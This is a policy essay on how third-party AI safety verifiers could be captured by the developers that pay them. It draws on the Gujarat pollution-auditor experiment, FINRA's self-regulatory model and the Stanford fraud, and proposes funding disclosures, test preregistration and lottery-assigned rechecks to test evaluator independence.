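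Suppose a verifier has two clients, each paying $10 million a year. It finds a serious weakness at one of them and thinks that reporting it would create a 30% chance of losing that client for three years, an expected loss of $9 million. If it keeps quiet, there might be a 10% chance that the government discovers the omission and takes away its licence. It would then lose both clients, so the expected loss over three years is $6 million, and the verifier is financially better off keeping quiet. The fear of lawsuits would add little deterrence, because the bill makes licensed verifiers immune unless wilful misconduct causes death or serious injury. If the developer had to keep its verifier for three years, the $9 million expected loss would disappear and the verifier would be better off reporting the weakness.

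Supporters of the bill expect competition to help. Fathom, which campaigns for independent verification, welcomes the prospect of a competitive market of verifiers. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argues that the system would draw on specialists' expertise and competitive incentives while the Commerce Department set standards for their skill and independence. Competition could well produce better tests, since a government department may struggle to keep up with the technology. But a developer may choose the most lenient verifier, and Ball anticipated the same danger with private certifiers.

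The strongest evidence that who hires an inspector affects the inspection comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the firms that audited their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Esther Duflo and colleagues, 2013) found that auditors reported about 7% of plants as breaking the limit on airborne particles, while independent checks put the share at 59%. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the limit, and the plants cut their pollution. The researchers made the changes together, so the experiment can't show which one mattered most, and measuring air pollution is simpler than evaluating a frontier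 model.

Congress could copy the Gujarat design by having the Commerce Department collect the fees and assign a verifier to each developer for a fixed term. Trahan's revised bill and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act both rely on independent verifiers, according to Hashim and colleagues, so such a rule would fit well in either. The SAFE AI Act would instead put government evaluators inside the companies.

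Government evaluators would depend less on developers but more on politicians. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that staff at the federal centre that tests AI models, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, have been reporting informally to a White House office, although the centre is supposed to be an independent part of the Commerce Department. Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary would appoint the under secretary responsible for licensing. An administration that wanted a favoured company to pass could pressure that official as easily as a developer could pressure a verifier. Giving verifiers the right to publish directly would help, since the July bill leaves publication to the developer.

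### A self-regulator for AI

Leading AI companies have proposed an organisation of their own to oversee safety standards, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises American brokers. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) mentions reports that the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had discussed the idea with the industry by July. The law firm describes what the organisation would do but not who would pay for it or sit on its board, which would determine how independent it was.

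Brokerages that deal with the public generally have to join FINRA and pay it fees based on their income, trading and number of employees. FINRA can fine them or expel them from the business. Its members elect some of the governors, but governors from outside the industry must outnumber those from within. The SEC approves FINRA's rules and can overrule its disciplinary decisions.

If the AI companies adopted all of these arrangements, developers would pay by a formula, outsiders would hold most of the board seats and a government agency would make the final decisions. If they adopted only the name, the result might resemble the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) without the insurer, with voluntary dues and private findings.

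Even an exact copy of FINRA for AI would have a problem because it would have so few members. FINRA supervises more than 3,000 firms, so it can usually expel one without endangering its budget. An AI body funded equally by six companies would lose 17% of its income if one left, so it would depend heavily on each of them, as a small liability pool does. Six companies could also agree among themselves on weak standards far more easily than 3,000 could. The body would therefore need a financial reserve, compulsory membership and a strong agency overseeing it, as the SEC oversees FINRA. No American agency yet has that role for AI.

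In 2009 a committee of FINRA's own board found that FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, had received credible warnings from at least five sources between 2003 and 2005 that the financier Allen Stanford might be selling fraudulent certificates of deposit. The authorities did not stop the scheme until 2009, after investors had lost billions of dollars. The committee put much of the blame on examiners' doubts about whether the certificates fell within their powers. An AI body would face similar doubts if its rules covered models on public sale but not internal prototypes like the one behind the Hugging Face break-in.

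### What an outsider could check

The easiest first step would be for an evaluator to publish the share of its income that comes from each funder, counting credits and free access as well as cash, and the date each grant ends. If one developer supplies 60% of the money and its grant expires in March, readers have reason to be cautious about a lenient report on that developer in February.

An evaluator's contract with a developer shows who chose the tests, who may remove text and how long the developer can delay publication. The evaluator could also register its planned tests with a third party before starting, as medical researchers do with trials, so that readers could see whether any were missing from the report. For each report, the evaluator could give the number of redactions and the days between finishing and publishing.

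Staff records would show whether people regularly leave to work for a company they have just assessed. A few such moves prove little in so small a field, but if the jobs tended to go to the most lenient assessors, that would be strong evidence that the body was not independent.

The results are harder to compare, because a developer that invites inspection may be more careful than one that doesn't. The government could address this by sending a second team, chosen by lottery, to repeat a sample of the tests, much as the researchers in Gujarat rechecked pollution readings. If evaluators chosen by developers kept finding fewer problems than the second team found in the same models, the choice of evaluator would be the most likely explanation.

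The best single check of a safety body's independence is whether its funding and access continued after it published its most damaging findings about a company that provides either. The Health Effects Institute passes, because carmakers were still funding it long after the 2000 study. METR and OpenAI's other assessors have had their new access for only a few weeks, so it is mostly too early to judge them by this check.
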